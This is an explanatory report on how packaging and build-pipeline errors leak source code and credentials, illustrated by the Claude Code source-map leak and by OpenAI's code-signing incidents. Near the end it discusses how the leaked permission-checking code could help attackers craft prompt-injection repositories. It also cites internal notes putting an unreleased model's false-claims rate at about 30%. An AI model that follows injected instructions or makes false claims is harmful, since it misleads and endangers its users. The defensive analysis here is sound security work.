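# Packaging and build pipeline mistakes as a cause of security failures at frontier AI labs

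## How software is built and published, and where private material slips in

Software companies rarely give customers the code their engineers write. Automated steps turn that code into something smaller and easier to install, which the company publishes for anyone to download. Packaging and build pipeline mistakes are errors in those steps. Some put private files into the product, and others leave a password or access key where outsiders can read it. Both are accidental disclosures, because the company itself exposes the material before anyone breaks in.

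Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models, publish software much as everyone else does and make the same mistakes. In March 2026, Anthropic shipped a version of its coding tool Claude Code with a debugging file that contained about 512,000 lines of the program's original source code. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) traces the leak to a misconfigured packaging rule.

### One release, from repository to customer

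Suppose a lab sells a command-line tool, which customers run by typing commands in a terminal. The lab's engineers write the tool in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with added type checks, and keep the code in a repository, which records every change to every file. The repository also holds a lot of material that customers should not get, such as tests, notes to colleagues and half-finished features. To release the tool, the lab runs a build pipeline (often called CI/CD), a set of automated steps that compile, test, sign and publish the software, usually on a rented server.

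Early in the build, a bundler merges the tool's source files and the third-party libraries they use into one file or a few. It can also minify the code by stripping out spaces and comments and shortening names, so that `partnerPrice` might become `a`. Minified code runs the same and is tedious to read, but any secrets in its text strings remain readable because minifying leaves those strings intact. A bundler can also add strings that were never in the source. Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with its own bundler, has a setting that replaces each reference to an environment variable (a named value on the build machine) with the value itself. If the source reads `process.env.FOO` and `FOO` is `bar` on the build machine, the bundle contains `"bar"`. If the value were an API key, the key would ship in plain text, and a search of the repository would not find it. A narrower setting inserts only the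 variables whose names start with a chosen prefix.

Next, a packaging tool collects files into a single archive. The package manifest, a configuration file that names the package, helps decide which files go into it. The archive is called an artifact. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the file that a maintainer publishes for one version and that users install. More broadly, an artifact is anything a build delivers to users, including apps and container images.

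A company signs a desktop app with a code-signing certificate to prove that the app is its own. For a JavaScript package, the npm tool computes a checksum at publication, and computers that install the package check their download against it. These measures catch tampering after the build, but they don't detect a file that the company packed by mistake, because the signature or checksum covers that file too.

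Publishing uploads the artifact to a package registry, a public service from which developers download packages, such as npm for JavaScript (the tool and the registry share a name) or PyPI for Python. To protect internal code, a company can add `"private": true` to the manifest, which npm's *package.json* reference suggests as a way to prevent accidental publication. That setting doesn't help with a tool meant for customers. A mistaken release is also hard to undo, because npm never allows the same name and version number to be used again, even if the publisher removes the package. The company therefore can't replace the release with a clean archive under the same number.

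Debian, a Linux distribution, builds packages on its own machines from source that maintainers submit. The package registries npm and PyPI instead accept finished artifacts from wherever the maintainer built them, so they have no authoritative record of how each one was made. When Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from four registries of this kind using only public information, between about 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the published version, depending on the registry. Some mismatches came from files generated in the pipeline. A reviewer who has read every line in the repository may therefore not have seen everything in the release.

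In the last stage, installation, the customer's computer downloads and unpacks the archive. The customer can then open every file in it, including files the program never uses. The tutorial *Package foundations* describes the repository and the published archive as different products, and customers receive only the archive.

### Anatomy of a source map

Minification has a cost for the engineers as well. When the tool crashes on a customer's machine, the error report may point to column 48,211 of line 1 in a file that nobody wrote by hand. A source map is a debugging file that links such a position back to the original code. Here is a small one, for a minified file containing only `function a(b){return b*.8}`:

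```json
{ "version": 3,
  "sources": ["src/price.js"], "names": ["price"],
  "sourcesContent": ["// Partners pay 20% less\nfunction price(base) { return base * 0.8; }"],
  "mappings": "AACA,SAASA"
}
```

Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026) defines the fields. `sources` lists the original files, and `mappings` is a compressed table of positions in which each group of letters encodes a few numbers. `AACA` decodes to 0, 0, 1, 0, which means that column 0 of the minified line corresponds to source file 0, line 1, column 0. Lines are counted from zero, so line 1 is the second line of the original, where the function begins. `SAASA` decodes to 9, 0, 0, 9, 0. Each number is an offset from the previous value of the same field, so column 9 of the minified line corresponds to column 9 of the same original line. The final 0 refers to entry 0 in `names`, which gives the original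 name at that position, `price`.

The source text, if included, is in `sourcesContent`, an optional list in the same order as `sources`. Each entry is either a string or `null`. If the string holds the full text of the original file, as it does here, anyone with the map can write the file back to disk under its old name, comments included. In this example an outsider learns about the partner discount, which appears in the minified code only as an unexplained `.8`. If the entry is `null` or the list is missing, the map still reveals file paths, original names and the rough shape of the program, but a debugger must look for the source text elsewhere. Xie treats a map with only positions as a minor leak and one with a populated `sourcesContent` as complete disclosure. That seems right, although file paths and function names can still reveal an unannounced feature.

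Searching by file name is not enough to find every source map. By convention, a map has the name of the generated file plus `.map`, but the standard also allows the map to be embedded in the code file as encoded text. Bun's bundler can write the map to a separate file, with or without a comment in the bundle that points to it, or put it inline at the end of the bundle. By default it makes no map. The standard also allows a map to be divided into sections, each containing its own map, so a tool that looks for `sourcesContent` only at the top level could miss source text inside the sections.

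A compiler for a language such as C++ or Rust turns source code into machine instructions, and debug symbols link those instructions to names and line numbers in the source. On Linux, debug symbols are often stored inside the program file in a format called DWARF, and on Windows they are usually in a separate `.pdb` file. They typically reveal the names of functions and variables, the layout of data structures and the paths of source files, which is a real help to someone reverse-engineering the program. They usually leave out the source text, so the reader must still work out from machine code what each function does, but some compilers can embed the source if an engineer turns that option on.

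### How the packaging tools choose files

A source map on a build server harms no one. It becomes a disclosure when the packaging tool includes it, and each tool has its own rules for that. npm's work in this order:

1. If the manifest, `package.json`, has a `files` list, npm takes only what the list names. Where the list names a directory, npm takes everything underneath it. A `.npmignore` file at the top of the project then has no effect, although one in a subdirectory still does.
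2. If there is no `files` list, npm starts from every file in the project and drops whatever matches the patterns in `.npmignore`.
3. If there is no `.npmignore` either, npm falls back to the patterns in `.gitignore`, the file that lists what to keep out of the repository.
4. If the project has none of these, npm packs everything except some files that it skips by default.

npm applies two fixed lists in addition to these rules. It always includes `package.json`, the readme, the license and the files that the manifest's `main` and `bin` fields point to. It skips version-control folders, installed dependencies, editor leftovers and `.npmrc`, a settings file that can hold credentials. Neither list covers `.map` files or `.env` files, in which developers commonly keep passwords for local use. A command-line tool's `bin` file is the program itself, so if the bundler has written a source map into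 it, npm publishes the map whatever the selection rules are.

Because of the third rule, adding an exclusion can make npm publish more files. A project might list its password file, `.env`, in `.gitignore` and have no `.npmignore`, in which case npm leaves the passwords out of the package. If a developer then adds a `.npmignore` containing only `tests/` to make the download smaller, the next release will include the passwords, because npm uses only `.npmignore` when both files exist. Running `npm pack --dry-run` before the release would show the list of files to be published.

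In Python, the rules for which files get published depend on the build tool. The standard command, `python -m build`, normally produces a source distribution, from which others can rebuild the package, and a wheel, which is ready to install. With setuptools, a long-established build tool, the source distribution starts from a default set of files, which a file called `MANIFEST.in` can change. Lines beginning `include` or `recursive-include` add files, and lines beginning `exclude` or `prune` remove them. A `graft` line adds everything in a directory, including files put there after the line was written. Some of these added files can also end up in the wheel. Hatchling, another build tool, by default puts every file that `.gitignore` does not exclude into the source distribution. Because the two artifacts can differ a lot, a company that compiles its Python code before putting it in the wheel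 may still publish the readable originals in the source distribution.

Docker builds container images, which pack a program together with the operating-system files it needs. The build starts from a directory called the build context, and a `.dockerignore` file removes items from it. Many build scripts then contain the instruction `COPY . .`, which copies all that remains into the image. Docker adds a hazard that npm packages don't have. It stores an image as a stack of layers, roughly one for each instruction that changes files:

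```
COPY . .
RUN npm run build
RUN rm .env
```

The last line adds a layer with a marker that hides `.env`, while the layer from the first line still contains the file. A program running inside the container can't see it, but everyone who downloads the image receives all the layers and can unpack them one at a time. To prevent this, the company can keep the file out from the start, or build in one image and copy only the finished program into a second, clean image that it then publishes.

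### Why denylists go stale

Most of these files are denylists, which list what to leave out of the package and let everything else in. An allowlist, such as npm's `files` field, lists the only files the tool may publish. The two can produce identical packages when an engineer first writes them, but if someone later adds a file that neither list covers, the denylist lets it into the package and the allowlist keeps it out.

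Suppose the sample tool excludes `src/`, `tests/` and `.env`, and publishes one program file, `dist/cli.js`. Six months later, someone turns on source maps to track down a bug, and the build starts writing `dist/cli.js.map`. The new file gets published because nobody anticipated it when writing the denylist, so no pattern matches it. Setting `"files": ["dist/cli.js"]` would have kept it out of the package. Xie calls this configuration drift, where an ignore file that was once correct no longer covers everything the project produces.

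A file published by mistake may come from outside the project. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop apps, published npm packages without a `files` list, and in 2026 several releases accidentally included a debug log written by npm and a list of checksums. According to *build* (VerteDinde, 2026), the code change that fixed this, the files appeared to come from the release machinery rather than the repository, so a careful review of the repository would probably have found nothing wrong. The fix added an explicit allowlist, which cut the package from eleven files to nine and would also keep out other stray files from the same source. The checksum list only duplicated data already in the package, but the original selection rules did nothing to ensure that stray files would be harmless.

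An allowlist can be too loose. *Package foundations* uses `"files": ["dist", "README.md", "LICENSE"]` as its model, which publishes the source maps in `dist` with the code. That is fine for the open library it describes but would be a serious leak for a private product. The entries have to name individual files, or at least narrow patterns.

The stronger argument for allowlists, to my mind the decisive one in most guides, concerns how each method fails.

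If a developer leaves a needed file off an allowlist, the program breaks on installation and somebody complains within hours. An omission from a denylist can publish a private file while the program still works, so an outsider may be the first to notice. *Publishing what you mean to publish*, an older post on npm's blog, called the `files` list, which is an allowlist, "by far the safest way" to control a package's contents. Only 57,000 packages used one at the time, and the post suggested this was probably because the author has to take inventory of the package's files.

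### How a pipeline holds secrets

Source code gets out through file selection. Credentials can also get out another way, because the pipeline needs them to build and publish software. It may hold a registry token, a signing certificate and cloud storage keys. Credentials like these, including API keys, access tokens, passwords and private keys, are called secrets.

In the usual arrangement, an administrator enters the secret in the settings of the pipeline service, which stores it encrypted. When a job starts, the service decrypts the secret and passes it to the job, typically as an environment variable or a temporary file. The service also blanks out the value in the job's log, but the filter generally looks for the exact text, so it can miss a secret that some tool has re-encoded. Many logs are open to everyone in the company or, for public projects, to anyone.

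Encryption protects the secret only in storage. While the job runs, the secret is in plain text on a machine that also runs a lot of code from outside the company. Programs inherit the environment variables of the program that started them. Installing a third-party library can run a script written by the library's author, and test tools and bundler plugins run with the same access as the build itself. This code can read the secret without defeating any protection, because it all runs as the same user in the same job. Engineers can reduce the exposure by giving each secret only to the step that needs it and by publishing from a separate machine that runs no third-party code. Trusted publishing replaces the stored registry token with a short-lived credential issued to one identified pipeline.

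Secrets can also be published in the product itself, through the bundler setting described earlier. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web assets of a single organization, with its permission, and found that 113 of them (5.65%) sent live credentials to visitors. The organization already scanned its code for secrets before deployment. Gorijala lists five ways secrets get past such scans, including builds that insert environment variables and pipelines that replace placeholders with variables. In both cases, the repository contains only a name, and the value first appears in the finished artifact. A study of one organization that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud is limited evidence of how common this is at AI labs, but the mechanism would work the same way there.

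### Two kinds of failure, and what a lab can lose

A release can contain too much, or a credential can become readable. These problems overlap when a surplus file in a release holds a password, but they call for different responses. If strangers have already downloaded source code, the company can remove the package and ask for copies to be taken down, but it cannot make the code secret again. A leaked credential becomes harmless once it is revoked, meaning that it no longer works. Deleting the file in which it appeared is not enough, because anyone who copied the credential can do whatever it permits until it is revoked. With a registry token, an attacker can upload a malicious artifact under the real owner's name, which Solarin and colleagues call a publishing compromise.

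When a release includes files it shouldn't, an AI lab's most exposed asset is its agent code, or harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and permissions. Customers run much of this code on their own computers, so the lab has to ship it in some form. If the lab ships a minified version, a single source map included by mistake can reveal the original code.

Model weights, the numbers learned in training, would be the most serious loss, because whoever holds them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. But a frontier model's weights are enormous files stored in data centers, so they are unlikely to be included in an npm package unnoticed. A leaked key to that storage is the more plausible danger. Training methods, meaning the recipes, data choices and experimental results behind a model, can leak through a comment in published source code or a credential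 that opens an internal repository.

The main risk to customer data is leaked credentials, which may give access to databases of conversations and uploaded files, although a debug log packaged by accident could also contain customer data. A signing certificate is also a credential, and a thief who obtains one can make a hostile program look like the lab's own app. Revoking the certificate stops this but can also cause problems for genuine apps that customers have already installed.

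## Incident reports: source maps and debug files shipped by mistake

Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code twice in thirteen months, in February 2025 and on March 31, 2026. Claude Code is a command-line tool that lets Anthropic's models edit files and run commands on a developer's machine, and the company sells it without publishing the source. Both times, Anthropic's own release process, not an intruder, put the code where customers could read it.

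### The two leaks

There is little public evidence about the first leak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the exposed code revealed how the tool worked and connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and that Anthropic later removed the software and took the code down. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* attributes the leak to a source map error nearly identical to the later one.

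In March 2025, Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice about OpenAGI, a separate assistant that someone had built from TypeScript "extracted from the official Claude Code package" (GitHub, 2025). The builder had removed the login requirement, so OpenAGI ran on an API key alone. GitHub took down the repository and its copies, 15 in all. Anthropic also says in the notice that its public Claude Code repository, when first created, contained files it no longer shows, so some of the code may have got out that way too.

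The second leak was much bigger news. Version 2.1.88 of the npm package contained a 59.8 MB source map intended for internal debugging. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, had announced the find on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, with a link to an archive of the code. The code came to about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in some 1,900 files. Anthropic pulled the version from npm, and heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) reported that a version without source maps replaced it.

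### What Anthropic confirmed

In a statement to several news outlets, Anthropic said a Claude Code release had "included some internal source code" (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026) but had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company blamed a packaging issue and human error, and denied that there had been a security breach. The claim about credentials is easy to believe, because thousands of developers went through the code within hours and many of them would have looked first for a working password.

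Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, posted an explanation on X that gave an ITPro article its title, *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. He also wrote that such a mistake is never one person's fault, and blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra" (infrastructure).

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan it looked like someone had caused the leak by taking a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed the safeguards.

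The denial fits Cherny's account if the manual step was part of the normal process. In that case, somebody did the step wrongly or left it out, and no later check looked inside the archive. Cherny didn't say which, or what the step was for. A failure of this kind would be more worrying than an employee dodging adequate checks, because it would mean that the normal process had no working check for a stray 60 MB file, thirteen months after a similar file caused the first leak.

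### What outsiders inferred

Everything more specific than that comes from people outside the company. They could examine the package itself, so the file's name, size and contents are not in doubt. How the file got there is less certain, because the build had to produce a source map and npm separately had to pack it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* and Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* both attribute the leak to Bun, the toolkit Anthropic uses to bundle Claude Code, on the grounds that it generates source maps by default. This is doubtful because source maps are off by default in Bun's bundler, although an engineer could well have turned them on to make sense of crash reports.

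NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* offers a different theory, that a known bug in Bun produced maps even when developers had switched them off. The bug was real, but robobun (2026), the account that submitted a fix, traced it to the part of Bun that handles HTML bundles. Those are for web pages, and Claude Code runs in a terminal. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, also said the bug did not cause the leak, according to a comment in the online discussion *The Claude Code Source Leak*. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner is not neutral, but the technical details support him.

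Trend Micro and NodeSource both say that the project's `.npmignore` file lacked a line excluding `.map` files. That would explain the leak only if the package had no `files` list, which would have overridden the `.npmignore`. If there was a list, it must have been too broad, perhaps naming a whole directory. Gabriel Anhaia, a developer quoted by InfoQ, names both possibilities. Anyone with a copy of version 2.1.88 could narrow this down by reading its manifest, but that would not reveal what the manual step was, because a forgotten clean-up command or a publish from the wrong folder could produce the same archive.

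The accounts also differ on where the readable source was. Trend Micro says the map's `sourcesContent` field held all of it, and teiss' *Anthropic accidentally leaks Claude Code source via packaging error* says the map was enough to reconstruct the program. Axios and InfoQ report that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. NodeSource says the map both contained the source and pointed to the archive.

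The source code seems more likely to have leaked mainly through the copy embedded in the map. Debuggers read individual source files, not zip archives, so a bundler would have little reason to put a link to an archive in a map. The file size is also consistent with an embedded copy. At forty characters a line, 512,000 lines would take up about 20 MB of the 59.8 MB file, leaving ample room for third-party code and the table of positions. VentureBeat mentions the archive that Shou linked to but doesn't say who hosted it, and some reporters may have mistaken a copy made after the discovery for Anthropic's original.

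If Anthropic did leave an archive of its source in public storage, that was a second mistake, and neither deleting the npm version nor fixing the package rules would have corrected it. The company mentions only packaging in its statement.

### Copies and takedowns

By the time Anthropic removed the package, developers had made more than 40,000 forks (personal copies) of the code on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic turned to copyright law, as it had in 2025, and sent GitHub a takedown request. GitHub reported acting against a network of 8,100 repositories, but Anthropic then cut the request back to one repository and 96 forks, according to a PCMag story reprinted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the press the request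 had hit more repositories than intended.

Later coverage, such as *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), treats the 8,100 as separate notices. It is more probably the number of repositories that GitHub acted on at once. GitHub can apply a single notice to a repository and all its forks, as it did with the 15 repositories in 2025. This is quick, but it also affects forks that nobody has checked individually.

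Copyright was a poor tool for containing the leak. According to Slashdot, one programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, explaining on GitHub that this would keep the information available without the risk of a takedown. The rewrite became popular. Takedown requests work against copies of the code, but the useful part of the leak was how Anthropic had designed its agent, which did not depend on the exact code.

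### Malware that used the leak as bait

Trend Micro found that by April 1, about a day after the leak, criminals were offering fake "leaked Claude Code" downloads on GitHub. The downloads installed Vidar, which steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Some of the fake repositories appeared near the top of Google's results for searches such as "Claude Code download". The company identified 104 repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware.

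Two is a small number, and the leak probably changed the label on this malware more than the amount of it. The same group had apparently been running the scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products, including invented AI tools. The criminals didn't use Anthropic's code at all, only the publicity. Trend Micro also sells protection against this kind of attack, which is a reason to read its warnings with some care, although its technical findings are specific enough for others to check. (By coincidence, anyone who installed Claude Code through npm during a few hours that day risked malware from an unrelated compromise of axios, a library it depends on.)

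### Whether the leak cost Anthropic much

Some developers thought the reaction to the leak was overdone. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because the prompts were readable text inside the program and the rest was available as minified JavaScript. This argument has considerable merit. Outsiders had been working through the minified code for months before the leak, according to galratner's *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain*, a polemical post but plausible on this point. Axios also notes that developers had already reverse-engineered the tool.

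The leaked source contained information that competitors could not have found in the minified version that was already public, because that version lacked Anthropic's comments. VentureBeat reports that notes in the code put the false-claims rate of an unreleased model, code-named Capybara, at 29–30% in its eighth version, up from 16.7% in the fourth.

The source map also exposed unreleased features. The code contained dozens of feature flags, switches that turn parts of a program on or off, for work that Anthropic had not yet announced. They covered an assistant that keeps running in the background, a way to send long planning tasks to a remote model, and a virtual pet. According to *Inside Claude Code*, several of these flags compile to "false" in the published build. A bundler can delete code behind a switch fixed at false, since it will never run. NodeSource says that the background assistant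 had its own tools that do not exist in the public build at all. Outsiders could see the code missing from that build only through the source map.

The prompts were already public before the leak, but the comments and hidden features were not. For the rest of the code, which was most of it, the leak mostly saved people time. The original names, comments and division into files let a reader see in an afternoon how Anthropic had organized the agent's memory or its permission checks. A reader of the minified code would have had to work this out function by function.

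The leak's value to competitors is hard to judge. VentureBeat thought rivals could now build similar agents with "a fraction of the R&D budget". That seems too strong, because a good agent also needs a good model, and the leak did not include one. NodeSource adds that any competitor who read the code is now legally "contaminated", so it would struggle to prove its own product was independent work. That would deter a careful company more than an anonymous developer. The roadmap is probably the part of the leak that will lose its value soonest, because it is useful to rivals only until the features ship.

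The leaked code included a defense against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. According to Trend Micro, Claude Code could add fake tool definitions to its traffic to spoil the data for anyone recording it. Revealing this defense could have done more lasting damage than the other disclosures, because such decoys work best on people who don't know to look for them.

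The main argument that the leak could harm users concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or code repository in the hope that the model will follow them. VentureBeat argued that attackers who knew exactly how Claude Code decides when to ask permission could design repositories that trick it into running commands. The leak included more than 2,500 lines that check shell commands before they run, and an attacker could look there for gaps. However, attackers could already install Claude Code and test tricks on it for as long as they liked, and the minified version also contained the checks. The leak shortened the search, but it is not known whether anyone succeeded because of it. OECD's *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists no direct harm, but its text is AI-generated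 and dates from the time of the leak.

### Anthropic's remedy

Anthropic promised "measures to prevent this from happening again," but InfoQ noted soon after the leak that the company had given no details beyond withdrawing the faulty version. Cherny said in his post on X that the team had made "a few improvements to the automation" and that a couple more were coming.

It is difficult to judge the fix from Cherny's description, which could refer to either of two changes. An automated deployment step that runs the same commands as before would prevent manual slips, but it would still publish a source map if the settings included one. A check that opens the finished archive and refuses to publish if it finds a `.map` file would have stopped this leak whatever the cause.

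### Apple's App Store website

Apple made the same mistake when it launched a redesigned App Store website on November 4, 2025, with source maps switched on. Within hours, according to Escape's *Apple's App Store Source Map Leak*, outsiders could download the site's entire front-end code, the part that runs in a visitor's browser. One of them saved it with a browser extension and put it on GitHub, labeled "for educational purposes." According to PiunikaWeb (2025), it contained the complete source in TypeScript and Svelte (a toolkit for building web pages), including the code that requests data from Apple's servers. After a copyright notice, GitHub took down a network of 8,270 repositories, almost the same number as in Anthropic's first request.

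A website has no package manifest or archive to inspect before release, so an allowlist in `package.json` doesn't keep source maps off it. If the build writes maps into the folder that goes to the server, the company has published them. A minified script can end with a comment that gives the address of its map, and the browser fetches the map when someone opens the developer tools. Companies can prevent this by leaving maps out of the production build or by sending them to a private server that only their engineers can use.

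Apple was better placed than Anthropic in two ways. First, a website's owner can remove source maps without releasing a new version, although this doesn't remove copies that others have made. Second, a website's front-end code is among the least sensitive a company has, because it has to run in every visitor's browser and the important decisions usually happen on the server. Much of what makes Claude Code useful runs on the customer's computer, so the same kind of file exposed more.

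### Debug symbols in published games

Compiled programs can leak through symbol files, and some of the clearest examples come from video games. A programmer who goes by GalaXyHaXz spent about 1,200 hours reconstructing the source code of *Diablo*, which Blizzard released in the 1990s. The key was a symbol file that, GalaXyHaXz told Kotaku, "was accidentally left on the Japanese port", meaning the Sony PlayStation version, made by another company, Climax Studios. The file described every function, data structure and type in the game. A leaked test version of the same port contained another symbol file.

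The PC version also helped because it still contained debugging tools. Among them were what Kotaku Australia calls assert strings, messages that a program prints when something that should never happen does. They often include the source file's name and the line number. By combining the two sources, GalaXyHaXz could recover file names, function names and even line numbers close to the originals.

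GalaXyHaXz's account is the only evidence for how the file got onto the PlayStation disc, so the word "accidentally" is a reasonable guess. Even with the symbols as a labeled plan of the program, GalaXyHaXz needed 1,200 hours to write code that matched it. A source map that includes the source text requires no such work. A company that has shipped symbols by mistake therefore has a less urgent problem than one that has shipped a full source map, but if the product stays on sale for years, somebody may spend the time to reconstruct the code.

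How debug symbols leak depends partly on where they are stored. Retro Reversing's *Original Xbox Games with Debug Symbols* (2020) explains that PlayStation 2 games kept them inside the program file, while original Xbox games kept them in a separate file. A PlayStation 2 developer could leak the symbols by forgetting to strip them from the program. An Xbox developer had to copy an extra file onto the disc, which is closer to what happened with Claude Code. Retro Reversing says that most studios were careful and that few retail games have symbols.

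Even a carefully stripped program can contain source file names. In July 2026, Willison (2026) searched the installed Claude Code program for readable text. By then, Claude Code was available as a compiled program with Bun built in. The search found the names of 563 Rust source files, beginning with parts of Bun's bundler and development server. Bun is open source, so these names revealed nothing secret. In a private program, a path containing the name of an unannounced product could survive compilation in the same way.

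### Anthropic's open document store

Five days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had a different kind of accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone could open close to 3,000 files in Anthropic's website content management system (CMS) without logging in. They included unpublished material, such as a draft announcement of a powerful new model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the cause was "human error in the CMS configuration", that its AI tools had nothing to do with it, and that the files were early drafts and did not involve customer data or core systems.

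The error resembles a stale denylist, although no build pipeline was involved. Files in the store were public unless someone marked them private, so forgetting one setting was enough to publish a draft, and nothing visibly broke to warn the staff.

### What these incidents can and cannot establish

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that files can get from a private repository to the public. If the faulty release is still available, outsiders can also identify the file responsible, as they did for Claude Code and Apple's site. They usually can't see the internal decision that led to the mistake, and the exact setting that allowed Anthropic's source map into the release is still a guess.

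Reported incidents are very little help in estimating how often these leaks happen, because a leak is reported only when somebody notices it and discloses it. Shou announced the find publicly, but a competitor who had found the same file first would have had good reason to keep quiet. Even the number of Claude Code leaks is unsettled. Axios calls the 2026 leak the second, while InfoQ calls it "reportedly the third instance", apparently because more than one version in 2025 included source maps. Calculating a rate would also require the number of releases without leaks, which incident reports don't include.

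Escape says it found the same fault as Apple's in 70% of the organizations that use its security scanner. But those organizations chose to use a scanner, and Escape has a product to sell. The figure also doesn't distinguish maps containing a company's entire source from maps containing only positions and names, or private programs from those whose source is public. To find out how common serious leaks are, somebody would have to open many releases, including those nobody complained about.

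## Incident reports: exposed credentials in code repositories and build pipelines

A leaked credential, unlike leaked source code, does no harm if the company revokes it before anyone uses it. In 2026, OpenAI, LiteLLM and Together AI published reports on incidents in which they failed, or nearly failed, to revoke leaked credentials in time.

The incidents began in two ways. Together AI, and LiteLLM in October, accidentally put a working credential in a public repository. At OpenAI, and at LiteLLM in March, a company computer downloaded a poisoned library or tool that ran with access to credentials that had never been public. Only OpenAI is a frontier lab. The other two supply software and computing power to people who build on AI models, but they keep credentials in much the same places as a lab does.

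### Version tags that can move

On GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, engineers assemble a workflow partly from ready-made steps called actions, which outsiders often maintain. The workflow file can name the version it wants in two ways:

```yaml
- uses: example/sign-app@v4
- uses: example/sign-app@3d1f0a9c7be2465f8c01d7e94ab3560f12c8de77
```

The `v4` in the first line is a tag, a label that the action's owner can move to different code at any time. Owners often do this to deliver fixes, so people call such a tag "floating". The string in the second line is a commit hash, which permanently identifies one exact state of the code. The hash is safer, but somebody has to update it by hand or with a tool, and many projects use tags to avoid that work.

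The tj-actions incident of March 2025 made the risk widely known. An attacker changed the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub action used by thousands of repositories, to point to code that printed each build's secrets into its log. In public projects, anyone could read those logs. Workflows that referenced the tags ran the new code even though the projects' developers had changed nothing.

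### OpenAI's signing workflow and the Axios library

On March 31, 2026, the day of the Claude Code leak, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers hijacked the maintainer's npm account and added a dependency that installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

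One of the computers that downloaded the malicious version was in OpenAI's pipeline for signing its Mac apps. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the pipeline had access to the code-signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex coding tools and the Atlas browser. It also had access to the material OpenAI uses for notarization, Apple's check of an app before Macs will open it without a warning. An attacker would need both the certificate and the notarization material to make a convincing fake app.

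OpenAI concluded that the malware probably didn't get the certificate, based partly on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate and the order of steps in the job. This suggests that the malware ran before the certificate arrived, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. It also doesn't say whether the steps were in that order for safety or by chance.

The company was right to treat the certificate as stolen anyway, because wrongly assuming it was safe would have been very harmful. It hired a forensics firm, issued a new certificate, rebuilt its Mac apps and checked that it recognized everything notarized with the old credentials. Users had until May 8 to update.

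OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate immediately, because revocation makes macOS block new downloads and first launches of every app signed with it, including the genuine ones. The company stopped new notarization with the old certificate, so that macOS would by default block a fake app signed with it, and gave customers about a month to update. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse. An API key is much easier to replace, since usually only the company's own systems depend on it.

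OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referenced an action by a floating tag instead of a commit hash, and it did not set `minimumReleaseAge`, a package-manager setting that rejects versions published too recently.

The missing delay was probably the more important fault. A commit hash freezes the code of the action itself, but if that code installs libraries from npm whenever it runs, a frozen action can still fetch a library version published an hour ago. The malicious Axios release was available for only a few hours, so a delay of a single day would have kept it out. (OpenAI doesn't name the action or explain how it pulled in Axios, so it remains possible that the hash alone would have been enough.)

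A third weakness, implicit in OpenAI's account, is that the same workflow ran freshly downloaded outside code and handled the signing certificate. If OpenAI had signed the apps in a separate job that installed nothing, the malicious library could not have accessed the certificate, regardless of the tag or the delay.

### OpenAI's employee devices and TanStack

On May 11, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM (2026), the affected packages included the official Python library of Mistral AI, a French AI lab. Others belonged to TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites. Two OpenAI employees' devices installed some of the malicious TanStack packages.

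OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) came out two days later. The malware used the two employees' access to enter some of the company's internal source code repositories and copied what OpenAI calls "limited credential material". Those repositories contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac and Windows apps and, according to the Q&A at the end of the report, its Android apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials, but it replaced all the certificates, including the Mac certificate it had only just introduced because of Axios. Mac users had to update again by June 12.

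After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun rolling out the control it lacked in March, a release-age delay in its package-manager settings, along with software that checks the provenance of new packages. The rollout was phased, and the two devices had not yet received the new settings. OpenAI says these settings would have prevented the download, which is credible because the packages were brand new. The provenance check alone might not have helped, since the malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance attestations.

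OpenAI's explanation is about timing, but the bigger mistake was that two ordinary work computers had access to the certificates for every major platform. A release-age delay closes one way into an employee's computer, but malware in an email attachment or a thief with a stolen laptop would have had the same access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the certificates were files among the code or settings attached to the repositories. Either way, a company can avoid the problem by signing apps through a separate service that keeps the private key in dedicated hardware and never releases it.

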